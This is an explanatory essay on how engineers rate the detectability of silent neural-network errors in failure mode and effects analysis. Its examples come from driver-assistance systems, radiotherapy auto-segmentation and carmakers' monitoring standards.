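# Rating How Detectable Silent Neural Network Failures Are

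## Detection ratings and confident errors

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list the ways a product or process can fail and decide which to deal with first. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, dates the idea to 1949 and traces it to a United States military standard. Ford brought it into car-making in the 1970s, and hospitals and makers of medical products now use it too. Engineers give each failure three scores, including a detection rating for how likely the failure is to escape notice before it does harm. This rating is hard to assign for neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of written rules. Their wrong answers have the same form as their right ones, often with a high probability attached.

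### The worksheet

An FMEA team fills in a worksheet with one row for each failure mode, or way that something can go wrong. Each row lists the failure's cause, its effect, and the controls already in place. Quality Digest (2020) gives the example of a drill press that makes four reference holes in a metal flange. The failure mode is that the flange does not sit flat against its clamp. The cause may be an inattentive worker or a poor clamp, and the effect is four holes in the wrong places. Prevention controls make the cause rarer, while detection controls catch the failure once it has begun. The factory used a detection control that cost about $25 in 1980s money. It ran a current through the clamp's three contact points, so that the drill could not start unless the flange touched all three.

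The team then scores the row from 1 to 10 on severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). Severity is how bad the effect is and occurrence is how often the cause arises. The detection rating confuses people because a high number means poor detection, so a 10 means that existing controls will almost certainly miss the failure. Even Barsalou reverses the scale in one sentence, though his worked examples use it the usual way. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number (RPN), which lies between 1 and 1,000.

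One example is a driver-assistance system in which a network labels each road user as a car, a bicycle or a pedestrian. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection control | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera sends no picture | Broken cable | Car brakes late and hard | Timer that trips when pictures stop | 8 | 3 | 2 | 48 |
| Bicycle labelled as pedestrian | Few cyclists at dusk among the training pictures | Car expects walking pace, brakes late and hard | None | 8 | 3 | 10 | 240 |
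| Bicycle labelled as pedestrian | The same | The same | Monitor that rejects doubtful labels | 8 | 3 | 3 | 72 |

The monitor in the last row accepts or flags each output while the system runs. It doesn't change severity or occurrence, because the network makes the mistake as often as before and a mistake that gets through does the same harm. It lowers only D, from 10 to 3, which reduces the product from 240 to 72. Some customers demand action on every row whose product is above a fixed number, often 100, a practice that Barsalou advises against. With a threshold of 100, the monitor takes the mislabelled bicycle off the list of things to fix, so it matters whether the rating of 3 is justified.

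### Why the multiplication is disputed

It is hard to say what the 70 percent drop from 240 to 72 measures, because the ratings are ordinal. They rank failures without fixing the distance between one step and the next, so a D of 10 is worse than a D of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, argues that multiplication needs equal steps and a true zero, which the ratings lack. He also finds that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products, and some of the ties are absurd. A hazardous failure that strikes without warning in about one vehicle in three, and that designers have a moderately high chance of catching during design, scores 360. So does an equally common flaw of fit and finish that nobody can catch at that stage.

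Wheeler would write the three ratings side by side as a code, so that failures are ranked by severity first, then occurrence, then detection. One reader of his column objected that this puts 811, a rare and easily caught failure, ahead of 799, a slightly milder one that happens constantly and usually escapes detection. Another defended the RPN as an aid to engineering judgement, not a substitute for it. That is partly fair, but a cut-off at 100 leaves little room for judgement.

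The car industry has since moved to a lookup table. In 2019 the American and German industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook with a scheme called action priority, which rates each combination of S, O and D as high, medium or low. It gives most weight to severity and least to detection. If the priority is high, the team must improve the controls or write down why the present ones suffice. If it is medium, the team should do so, and if it is low, the team may. VDA QMC's *White Paper FMEA* (2023) describes action priority as a replacement for the RPN. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an American FMEA standard, also introduced action priority, but according to Barsalou it lets users choose either method. The RPN is still in use. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, applies FMEA to the process of developing machine-learning models and still describes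 risk as the product of the three ratings.

*FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a help page from the software vendor Relyence, reproduces the full table. These entries from the table show how a better detection rating affects the action priority.

| Occurrence | S 7–8, D = 10 | S 7–8, D = 3 | S 9–10, D = 10 | S 9–10, D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 6–7 | High | High | High | High |
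| 4–5 | High | Medium | High | High |
| 2–3 | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The mislabelled bicycle, at S = 8 and O = 3, goes from medium to low priority. If the team decided that late braking could kill the cyclist and raised S to 9 or 10, the same monitor would lower the priority from high to low. Better detection does not change the priority of frequent failures. For example, the $25 circuit on the drill press improved D from 8 to 2, but at S = 7 and O = 8 the priority stayed high.

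So action priority gives little credit for detection where failures are common and much more where they are severe and rare. That is awkward for a neural network. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of how machine learning fits the car industry's functional-safety standard, point out that training data may under-represent safety-critical cases because they are rare. A team testing a monitor on these cases will run into the same shortage.

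### Wrong outputs in normal form

The broken cable has a D of 2 because a timer can detect when the camera stops sending data. When the network labels a bicycle as a pedestrian, the output still arrives on time, with a plausible position and one of the three labels that the rest of the system accepts, so neither a timer nor a check for out-of-range values catches the error. This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong output in normal form with no error signal. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) uses the term more narrowly, for a wrong prediction with a high confidence score, and these are the hardest cases to detect.

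Salay and colleagues argue that neural networks do not introduce a new kind of failure. In their view, faults in a network's training data or design can only raise its error rate, and every resulting failure is an incorrect output for some input, which is also how most ordinary software fails. Existing methods of failure analysis would therefore still apply. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, agree that the list of faults depends on the task and would look the same for hand-written rules, but they want a much finer list, with "pedestrian mistaken for a car" and "car mistaken for a pedestrian" as separate entries because the consequences differ. Both points seem right. However, networks require more reliance on detection, because an engineer can read a rule to see when it will go wrong but cannot do the same with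 the millions of learned numbers inside a network.

It is hard to say how often AI systems fail silently in practice. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classified 53 percent of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent. The set is small and includes only failures that someone eventually found.

### Where the confidence comes from

The obvious detection control is to ask the network how sure it is. A classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the logits a₁ to aₙ into numbers that are positive and add up to 1:

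pₖ = exp(aₖ) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + … + exp(aₙ))

Engineers commonly read the largest softmax output as the network's confidence in its answer. If the logits for pedestrian, bicycle and car are 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the top class gets 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. Multiplying every logit by five gives 10, 5 and 0, which leaves the predicted label unchanged but raises the top class's output to about 0.99. Confidence depends on how far apart the logits are, and a network can produce more widely spaced logits without getting better at telling bicycles from pedestrians.

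Training pushes a network to produce large logits. The usual training label is "one-hot", meaning that it puts probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on all the others, even for a blurred picture that people would disagree about. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. If pedestrian is correct, the logits (2, 1, 0) give a penalty of 0.41 and the logits (10, 5, 0) give 0.007. The penalty never quite reaches zero, so scaling up the logits always lowers it for training pictures that the network already classifies correctly. Doing so sharply raises the penalty on pictures that the network gets wrong, but a large network may have few of those left in its training set. Aravantinos and Schlicht write that this procedure does not train networks to output realistic probabilities and that it encourages overconfidence.

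One repair is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant chosen on separate data. Dividing the logits 10, 5 and 0 by five brings the top probability back to 0.67. Scaling doesn't change the predicted label, so it doesn't correct any errors.

Rescaling fails for inputs far enough from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for the very common networks built from the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α moves it outward in a straight line. Because the regions are convex and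 finite in number, the line must eventually enter one region and stay there. From then on, the gaps between the top logit and the others grow in proportion to α. This continues the multiplication by five from the example above without limit, so the top probability tends to 1, whatever constant temperature scaling divides the logits by. The proof requires only that no two classes share the same linear part in a region, and the result holds for almost every direction.

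The theorem relies on scaling an input up without limit, which is impossible for camera images because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested the construction on four image classifiers, scaling up random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9 percent. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. They then forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range. Depending on the network, confidence still exceeded 95 percent on between 98.7 and 99.9 percent of these images.

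The ReLU architecture itself causes this overconfidence, at least for inputs very far from the training data. The same paper showed that an older design, the radial basis function network, spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes for such inputs. It also describes training ReLU networks to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. This training cut the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on photographs of house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26, but its mean confidence on CIFAR-100, which contains everyday photographs of other kinds of object, stayed at 0.76.

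### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* gives the example of a network that inspects products. If the network passes items with 99 percent confidence, about one in 100 of them should be unfit. These unfit items are confident errors, and even a perfectly calibrated model makes them. If it passes 10,000 items with 99 percent confidence, about 100 will be unfit, and they will have the same score as the 9,900 good ones.

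Calibration is a property of groups of outputs, but a detection control has to flag individual ones. A classifier that is right nine times in ten and reports 90 percent confidence on every input is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't warn of an error because it never varies. To be useful for detection, the score has to be lower for wrong outputs than for right ones. The medical-imaging study calls the prevention of silent failures "orthogonal" to calibration, since a perfectly calibrated classifier can still produce many of them.

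### Counting what a monitor catches

As Aravantinos and Schlicht note, a fault is either present or absent, so a confidence score becomes a detection control only when someone sets a threshold. Suppose a network gives 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong, and an engineer sorts them by confidence.

| Stated confidence | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 70 |
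| Above 0.9 | 40 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

If the monitor flags every answer at or below 0.9, it catches 60 of the 100 errors, so its miss rate, the share of errors it fails to flag, is 40 percent. It also flags 90 of the 900 right answers, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Flagging only answers below 0.7 lowers the false-alarm rate to about 2 percent but raises the miss rate to 70 percent. The miss rate is the figure closest to what D is meant to express. Car-safety engineers ask for roughly its complement, diagnostic coverage, which is the share of faults that a mechanism detects.

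Researchers more often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. The table has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in 50,700 pairs and ties in 35,100, so the AUROC is (50,700 + 17,550) / 90,000, or about 0.76. It is the same for both thresholds above, even though their miss rates are 40 and 70 percent, so an AUROC cannot justify a detection rating until someone has also fixed the threshold and counted the misses.

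*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on users' own devices and tested whether any visible feature of its confident answers separates the wrong ones from the right ones. A classifier given only those features reached an AUROC of 0.55, which the audit's statistical test treated as equivalent to chance. The model's stated confidence did not help much either, because it averaged about 99 percent. Response length carried some information on reasoning problems (0.68) and next to none on factual questions (0.51).

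### Familiar, shifted and hostile inputs

Each of these rates applies only to the inputs on which it was measured. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that research on catching classifier errors had split into largely separate fields. Each field had its own tests, which either left out many relevant methods or ignored large parts of the relevant sources of failure. A single worksheet row for "wrong label" also combines different sources of failure. Three rows are safer, because a monitor can deserve quite different ratings in each.

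When inputs resemble the training set, the network still makes some mistakes, but its confidence at least roughly matches its accuracy. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network was right on 91.1 percent of its test pictures and had a mean confidence of 94.9 percent.

Under distribution shift, the data a network sees in use differ from its training data. The objects may be the same but look different, as in fog or through a new lens, or they may belong to no class that the network has. When Hein and colleagues showed the CIFAR-10 network photographs of house numbers, every possible label was wrong. Confidence separated these pictures from the familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.85, but a threshold that accepted 95 percent of the familiar pictures also accepted 78 percent of the house numbers. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) argue that the top softmax probability misses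 so much because it is a single number computed from the network's internal features, and many changes in those features barely move it. Their own detector, which also measures how typical the features are for the predicted class, matched or beat the softmax probability in 382 of 385 comparisons under shift by their main measure. The gains were largest on natural shifts, where, they write, deployed models are most exposed.

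When an adversary chooses inputs to cause the error, occurrence is no longer a natural frequency, because the attacker can repeat whatever works. The confidence score can also become misleading. When Hein and colleagues slightly altered test pictures in such an attack, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on them rounded to 1.000 and the AUROC was 0.034. This is far worse than chance, since the network gave the altered picture higher confidence than a clean one in about 97 of 100 pairs. Good results on random inputs gave no protection. A CIFAR-10 network they trained to give low confidence on plain noise, without searching for the worst cases, told noise from real pictures with an AUROC of 1.000. The same network's AUROC was 0.032 on noise they had adjusted to raise its confidence.

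## Radiotherapy: how human review changes the rating of a model error

Radiotherapy treats cancer by aiming beams of radiation at a tumour. Staff first scan the patient, outline the tumour and the organs to spare, and calculate a treatment plan, which colleagues check before treatment starts. Neural networks now do some of the outlining. The main control for detecting a network's errors is often a person, so the rating depends on how many of those errors the person catches. Radiotherapy teams can express this as a number because their detection scale assigns a percentage to each rating.

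### A detection scale with percentages

Huq, Fraass and colleagues (2016) published the scale for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) in *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM*. Each D value stands for an estimated probability that a failure goes undetected throughout treatment.

| D | Probability of going undetected | Missed out of 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% or less | 0.1 or fewer |
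| 2 | 0.2% | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 4 | 1% | 10 |
| 5 | 2% | 20 |
| 6 | 5% | 50 |
| 7 | 10% | 100 |
| 8 | 15% | 150 |
| 9 | 20% | 200 |
| 10 | More than 20% | More than 200 |

The steps between ratings are very uneven. Going from 2 to 1 means cutting misses twentyfold, while going from 9 to 8 means cutting them by a quarter. Any miss rate above 20 percent gets a 10, so a check that catches three errors in four is rated the same as no check. The confidence threshold that missed 40 of 100 errors in the earlier count would get a 10 on this scale. To keep its rating of 3, the monitor in the mislabelled bicycle example could miss at most one error in 200.

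Occurrence ratings also correspond to percentages, from 0.01 percent for an O of 1 to more than 5 percent for an O of 10. Severity ratings range from no effect to catastrophic.

Huq and colleagues scored every failure as if the clinic had no specific checks, because existing checks may be misplaced or ineffective, and a team that assumes they work will not find that out. The team adds checks after scoring, using a fault tree, a diagram that traces how a failure spreads. An "or" gate in the tree means that any one of several faults is enough to cause the next failure, while an "and" gate means that all of them must happen together, as when an error gets through only if the check on it also fails. Huq and colleagues advise against relying on a single check, because the procedure has no protection left when that check fails. They also concede that teams will choose D largely by expert opinion,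 so the percentages in the table are usually guesses.

### A worksheet for a network that finds tumours

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, applied the scale to a simplified clinic in which a network looks for tumours in PET/CT images, which combine a scan of a radioactive tracer with an X-ray scan of the body. A physician reads the network's output along with the images and decides on treatment. Four rows of the worksheet are most relevant here.

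| Failure | Cause | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model output | Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Faulty model output | Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Faulty model output | Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Physician misinterprets the data | Faulty model output | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |

A model is non-robust if small changes in its input can make its output wrong. Mercolli and colleagues assume that the clinic knows nothing about the model's robustness and therefore has to expect the worst. D is 10 because the network might overlook a tumour, and if no experienced specialist reviewed the images, nobody would notice before the treatment decision.

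They rightly warn that the values "should not be used as a reference for a real FMEA". An O of 3 means about one failure in 2,000, which is low for a model that they tell the clinic to treat as unreliable. The last row is even odder, because its O of 6 allows faulty output to mislead the physician in up to 0.5 percent of cases, several times the rate at which the model produces faulty output in the three rows above. They also give it a D of 2, which means that someone later in the process catches 998 of every 1,000 resulting misinterpretations, but they don't explain who.

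The rating of 3 for improper input, meaning data outside the range for which the model is valid, is also hard to defend. Mercolli and colleagues reason that the data pipeline will keep out gross mistakes, such as an MRI scan sent to a network that expects PET/CT, and that the output from improper input will be fairly easy to recognise as faulty. But if the pipeline stops the gross mistakes, the remaining improper inputs are subtle, such as an unfamiliar scanner setting or unusual anatomy, and these are more likely to produce plausible output. Similarly, in Huq and colleagues' hypothetical example of dose errors, people notice the largest errors most easily, and the risk number peaks for medium-sized errors. The network's own confidence may not help either. Hein and colleagues' photograph classifier was confident about most pictures of house numbers, which were improper input for it.

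A German clinic gave a comparable failure a much worse rating. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) describes a research network at the university hospital in Erlangen that outlines tumours on planning scans. On a follow-up scan, it marked a metastasis that doctors had already treated and brought under control. The general failure is that the network marks diseased but non-cancerous tissue, such as a bleed, as malignant. The clinic scored this failure S = 8, O = 2 and D = 7. A D of 7 means that 10 percent of such failures go undetected, twenty times the share for a D of 3. This is also an expert rating, but of a failure that staff had seen.

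Some worksheets leave out the network's mistakes. Cavus, Bulens and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and efficiency of a fully automatic workflow for auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*, compared manual and automatic ways of running three commercial outlining networks at a Belgian hospital. Automation removed eight of eleven failure modes, including choosing the wrong scan (RPN 315). All eleven concerned the handling of files, patients and settings. The analysis stopped when the outlines were ready for review, so it did not include badly drawn outlines as a failure mode. Cavus and colleagues suggest a separate FMEA for each network, since the networks can cause their own failures.

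### How much an "and" gate is worth

The Bern group relies on physicians to address the D of 10. In their fault tree, a faulty output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to recognise the error. Mercolli and colleagues argue that, because of this "and" gate, the clinic could concentrate its quality assurance on the decision-making step and lower D in a second round of scoring. Even an unreliable model could then be part of a safe workflow.

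The logic is sound, but the gate doesn't say how far D should fall. The probability that an error reaches the patient is

P(model wrong) × P(physician misses the error, given that the model is wrong)

The occurrence score (O) rates the first factor, and the detectability score (D) rates the second. For the non-robust model, a physician who misses 10 percent of the errors gives a D of 7, which lowers the risk priority number (RPN) from 240 to 168. Lowering it to 72 requires a D of 3, which means the physician misses only one error in 200. Mercolli and colleagues don't propose a new value.

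The second factor should be the physician's miss rate on scans the network gets wrong, not on ordinary scans, because the scans that defeat the network may be hard for people too. The physician may also see the network's answer before forming a view. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little checking, would then raise the miss rate on these scans. An overlooked tumour is especially hard to catch because the network draws nothing on the image for the physician to question.

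Mercolli and colleagues note that human review would still be a single barrier and may not be enough when the stakes are high, so they also recommend regular in-house tests of the model with corrupted and deliberately misleading inputs. The published version, *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024), adds practical measures such as more time for reading images and sign-off by two people.

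That version also misstates a D of 10 as a failure that people detect in at most 20 percent of cases. On the AAPM scale, a failure gets a 10 when more than 20 percent of cases go undetected, which means a detection rate below 80 percent. If a physician catches half of the network's errors, the failure should get a 10 on the AAPM scale but would get a lower rating on the misquoted one.

### The Radiation Planning Assistant

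*A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) gives a fuller example of rating the same failures before and after a set of checks. The team, at the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center, analysed the Radiation Planning Assistant, a tool they had built to plan cervical cancer treatment automatically. The tool found the pelvic bones by matching each new scan to a library of scans with known outlines. It contained no neural network for outlining, but the study is useful here because it shows how the team gave credit to checks.

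Three physicists and a radiation oncologist listed the 30 steps of the process. The physicists then identified 68 failure modes with 113 causes, and six colleagues in South Africa and Botswana reviewed the list. The three physicists agreed on scores using the AAPM scale. They could base some occurrence scores on tests with about 500 patient scans, but had no such data for detection.

The quality-assurance programme had automatic and manual checks. For some steps, a second algorithm repeated the work by a different method, and the software flagged the plan if the results disagreed. Other automatic checks compared a result with its expected value or range. Staff also had to answer specific questions on screen and follow a guided review of the plan.

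To turn these checks into ratings, the group judged whether each one was very, moderately or somewhat effective against a given failure. A very effective check still missed 20 percent of the failures that had previously gone undetected, a moderately effective one missed 50 percent and a somewhat effective one missed 80 percent. For example, a failure with an initial D of 6 goes undetected in 5 percent of cases. A very effective check misses a fifth of those, or 1 percent of all cases, which lowers the D to 4.

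| Failure and cause | Added checks | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong centre point for the beams, algorithm error | Second algorithm, guided manual check | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong centre point, other markers visible in the scan | The same | 8 | 5 |
| Wrong beam outline, algorithm error | Second algorithm, manual review | 6 | 4 |
| Scan covers too small an area, human error | Question to the user | 7 | 6 |
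| Prescription wrongly left at its default | None | 7 | 7 |
| Physician doesn't review the plan fully | None | 10 | 10 |

Across all causes, the median D fell from 5 to 3 and the average RPN from 91 to 68. The number of causes with an RPN of 200 or more fell from 15 to 7.

In the first row, a D of 8 means that 15 percent of failures go undetected. One very effective check would leave 3 percent, which is still too many for a 4, so the group seems to have multiplied the credit for two checks, as though each missed errors independently of the other. That assumption is risky in the second row, where the tool locates the centre point from three markers on the patient's skin. Both algorithms do so by searching for bright objects in the scan, so a stray wire could mislead both. Kisling and colleagues acknowledge that such a wire could weaken the automatic comparison, which may be why this row improved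 less.

Kisling and colleagues set the 20, 50 and 80 percent figures by consensus. Their ratings from before the programme also assumed a clinic where physicists already reviewed the plans. So the improvement from 5 to 3 is a careful estimate of what the checks should do, and they say they will need data from actual use to test it.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Clinics that quantify human review tend to choose a favourable figure. The clinic at Erlangen assumes that a four-eye check, in which a second person checks the first person's work, misses a fixed 10 percent of errors, which gives a D of 7.

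The measurements summarised in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* (Kim, Juneja and Viscariello, 2024) are less encouraging. In an analysis of incident reports by Gopan and colleagues, physicists' review of treatment plans caught 38 percent of the errors that passed through it. The miss rate of 62 percent is well above the threshold for a D of 10. Gopan and colleagues later planted errors in simulated plans and again found that a single review rated a 10 overall, although reviewers caught some kinds of error often enough for a 6. At Siebert and colleagues' clinic, however, a second review found nothing that the first had missed. Kim and colleagues take this to imply a D of 1, but the result would be the same if both reviewers had overlooked the same errors.

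If the physician in the Bern worksheet performed like the reviewers in the incident analysis, the "and" gate would stop 38 percent of the model's errors. D would remain at 10, but the review would still be well worth having because it would prevent more than a third of the harm.

These figures don't isolate automation bias, because they cover errors in treatment plans generally rather than cases in which a network had suggested the wrong answer. If reviewers defer to a network, they will catch fewer of its errors than these rates suggest. Kisling and colleagues worry about this overreliance. They also report from earlier work that non-specialists were unlikely to spot wrong beam outlines reliably, even with correct examples beside them. A clinic could measure the conditional probability needed for D by giving its reviewers scans with some outputs known to be wrong, and comparing what they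 catch with what colleagues catch when reading the same scans unaided.

### Estimating a miss rate from two checks

Planting errors takes effort, and a clinic's ordinary records don't show how many errors everyone missed. Kim and colleagues found a way to estimate that number when staff perform the same check twice, as many clinics do, once before treatment and once in the first week of treatment. Staff only have to record each error they catch and which check caught it.

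Suppose N errors occur and each check independently misses a share q of the errors that reach it. The first check catches N(1 − q) errors and misses Nq. The second check then catches Nq(1 − q). Dividing the number of errors caught by the second check by the number caught by the first gives the miss rate, q.

If the first check catches 45 errors and the second catches 5 more, q is 5/45, or about 11 percent. The estimated total is 45 / (1 − 0.111), or about 50.6 errors, so roughly 0.6 of an error got past both checks. One check alone would have a D between 7 and 8. The two together miss about 1.2 percent of errors, which puts D close to 4. Dividing the estimated total by the number of plans also gives the occurrence rate.

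Over 2,358 chart checks in their clinic, Kim and colleagues counted eight dose-calculation errors at the first check and two at the second. That makes q 25 percent. The two checks together miss about 6 percent, and D and O are both about 6. An AAPM expert panel had given the same failure a D of 4.7 and an O of 4.4. Kim and colleagues conclude that the panel's O doesn't fit their clinic, but that its D still might because the counts are so small. If the first check had caught just one of the two errors it missed, q would have been 11 percent and D about 4.

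The method also needs both checks to be equally good. If the second check is more hurried, it finds fewer of the remaining errors, and the formula underestimates how many there were. Kim and colleagues point out that O and D would then both be too low.

Errors that neither check can catch distort the estimate more. If the example with 45 and 5 catches also included 50 errors that look normal to any reviewer, the counts would not change, and the formula would still give a miss rate of 11 percent per check. But about half of all the errors would have passed both checks, which deserves a rating of 10. Silent failures of a neural network may well be errors of this kind.

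Rerunning a monitor is the extreme case. A deterministic monitor always gives the same output for the same input, so if it catches 45 of 100 errors on the first run, it will flag the same 45 on the second and miss the same 55. With no new catches, q is 0/45, or zero, and the formula gives a D of 1 even though the monitor misses more than half of the errors. The second check therefore has to be able to miss different errors from the first.

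### Do expert ratings match the record?

Most clinics have neither planted errors nor paired counts, and rely on a group of experts. In its *TG100 Implementation Guide*, the AAPM tells such groups not to worry about finding the perfect score, because none exists, and says that two groups may well produce different analyses. This advice is reasonable for finding the weak points of one department, but less so if a low D is supposed to show that a model is safe to use.

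Detection seems to be the hardest of the three scores to agree on. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) had nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario score 63 failure modes on the AAPM scale. The physicists discussed the items they differed on most and could then revise their scores. They still disagreed more about detection than about occurrence or severity, partly because their centres use different equipment and procedures.

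Rangel and colleagues suggest that action priority, the car industry's lookup table, is less affected by such disagreement, but their results only partly support this. With average scores, the table put eight failures in the high or medium category. When they used the highest score anyone had given for each factor, the number rose to 38. The list from the older method, based on the RPN and severity, grew only from 24 to 30, though that method takes roughly the top quarter of RPNs by design.

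Koo, Shin and colleagues (2019), a Korean team, compared expert scores with reported incidents in *Radiotherapy Risk Estimation Based on Expert Group Survey*. They sorted 1,163 reports from an international incident database into 144 types and asked 19 physicists from 19 institutions to score each type. They then multiplied O by D, as a measure of how often a failure should occur and go undetected, and compared the result with the number of reports. The ten highest-ranked types in the survey and the ten most reported types did not overlap. Five of the physicists' ten concerned the preparatory scan, while seven of the ten most reported concerned the treatment sessions.

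Koo and colleagues still call FMEA a good predictor in general, since the two gradings differed by an average of 0.8 on a five-point scale. That seems too generous, because teams use FMEA to decide what to fix first, and the two lists would have given them entirely different priorities. But the comparison was also unfair to the physicists. The reports came mainly from European clinics, while one of the physicists' top concerns was inconsistent spelling of Korean names in English-language software. Each patient also has 20 to 30 treatment sessions, so there are more chances for something to go wrong at that stage.

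Hospital studies of other parts of the worksheet found similar gaps. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, which examined two antibiotics, found little relationship between the teams' probability scores and how often staff reported the same failures. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a British study of lung radiotherapy, found that the worksheet had not covered 13 of 38 incidents.

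Incident reports are a poor measure of D because somebody has to notice a failure before reporting it. A failure that always escapes detection deserves a 10 but generates no reports. At Erlangen, 12 of the 23 failures that the experts had listed in advance drew no reports in 15 months. Kornek and colleagues had decided beforehand never to lower an occurrence score for lack of reports, since staff may not have reported what happened. It makes sense not to lower a network's detection rating for lack of reports either.

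## Car industry worksheets: tests before release and monitoring on the road

The radiotherapy scale has a single D rating for everything that might catch an error before it harms a patient. Under the 2019 AIAG and VDA handbook, carmakers instead use a design FMEA to rate the tests that engineers run before production, and a separate supplement to rate the monitoring that runs while someone is driving. AIAG lists General Motors, Ford, Stellantis, BMW and Volkswagen among the companies that accept the handbook, so many suppliers of driver-assistance software will have to decide which worksheet a control belongs in.

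### The design score

In Omnex's *System FMEA / DFMEA / DVP&R* (2019), a training course on the handbook, D measures how reliably a control reveals a failure or its cause before release for production. The scale has three kinds of test. A pass-fail test checks a product against a fixed requirement, a test to failure pushes it until it breaks, and a degradation test tracks how its performance declines. The table below paraphrases the scale and includes a 2020 correction at D = 7.

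| D | Maturity and timing of the test | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No test procedure yet | None |
| 9 | Test not designed for this failure or cause | Any of the three |
| 8 | New and unproven | Any of the three |
| 7 | New and unproven, but with time left to modify production tools | Pass-fail |
| 6 | Proven, but so late that a failed test may delay production | To failure |
| 5 | The same | Degradation |
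| 4 | Proven, with time left to modify production tools | Pass-fail |
| 3 | The same | To failure |
| 2 | The same | Degradation |
| 1 | Earlier tests showed that the failure cannot occur, or the method always detects it | Any |

Only the last row refers to the share of faults that a test catches. A team can improve D from 6 to 3 by running the same test earlier. Rewarding earlier tests makes commercial sense, because late discoveries lead to expensive rework, according to VDA QMC's brochure on the new method, *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*. But since a design D depends on when the test is run, it can't be converted into a miss rate.

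D = 7 originally meant a proven pass-fail test that came late. The June 2020 correction sheet in the Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2020) changed this to a new, unproven test with enough time left to modify production tools. The grading is so fine that an unproven pass-fail test can now get an 8 or a 7 depending only on the schedule. A proven pass-fail test that comes late no longer seems to have a row. AIAG says the corrections don't change the method, which is true of the overall procedure, but this one does change what a 7 means.

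The scale has to be adapted for neural networks. For a network that detects pedestrians, a pass-fail test could require it to find 99 percent of the people in a set of pictures. In a test to failure, engineers could darken each picture until the network no longer detected the pedestrian, and in a degradation test they could plot the miss rate as the pictures got darker. Instead of time to modify production tools, they would need time to collect more pictures and retrain the network. A D of 1 is probably out of reach. Salay and colleagues note that a learned component is seldom fully correct even on its test data, so engineers must assume that it will sometimes fail.

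### The monitoring score

The supplement is called FMEA-MSR, for monitoring and system response. It replaces occurrence with a frequency rating (F) for how often the fault arises in use, and detection with a monitoring rating (M) (Quality Training Portal, *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs*). A design with no monitoring doesn't need the supplement. SAE International added a version to its own standard in 2021, and VDA (2025) still treats FMEA and FMEA-MSR as separate methods. *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response of Electronic Power Steering* (Chiyedu Rajasimha, Arjun and Gowdra Chandrashekhar, 2022) presents a worked concept for a typical use.

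M depends on the system both detecting a fault and responding to it fast enough. The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time between a fault and a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The fault-handling time interval is how long the system takes to detect the fault and respond, and it has to fit within the fault-tolerant time interval. The original handbook mixed up the two intervals in several places, and the 2020 sheet corrected these errors.

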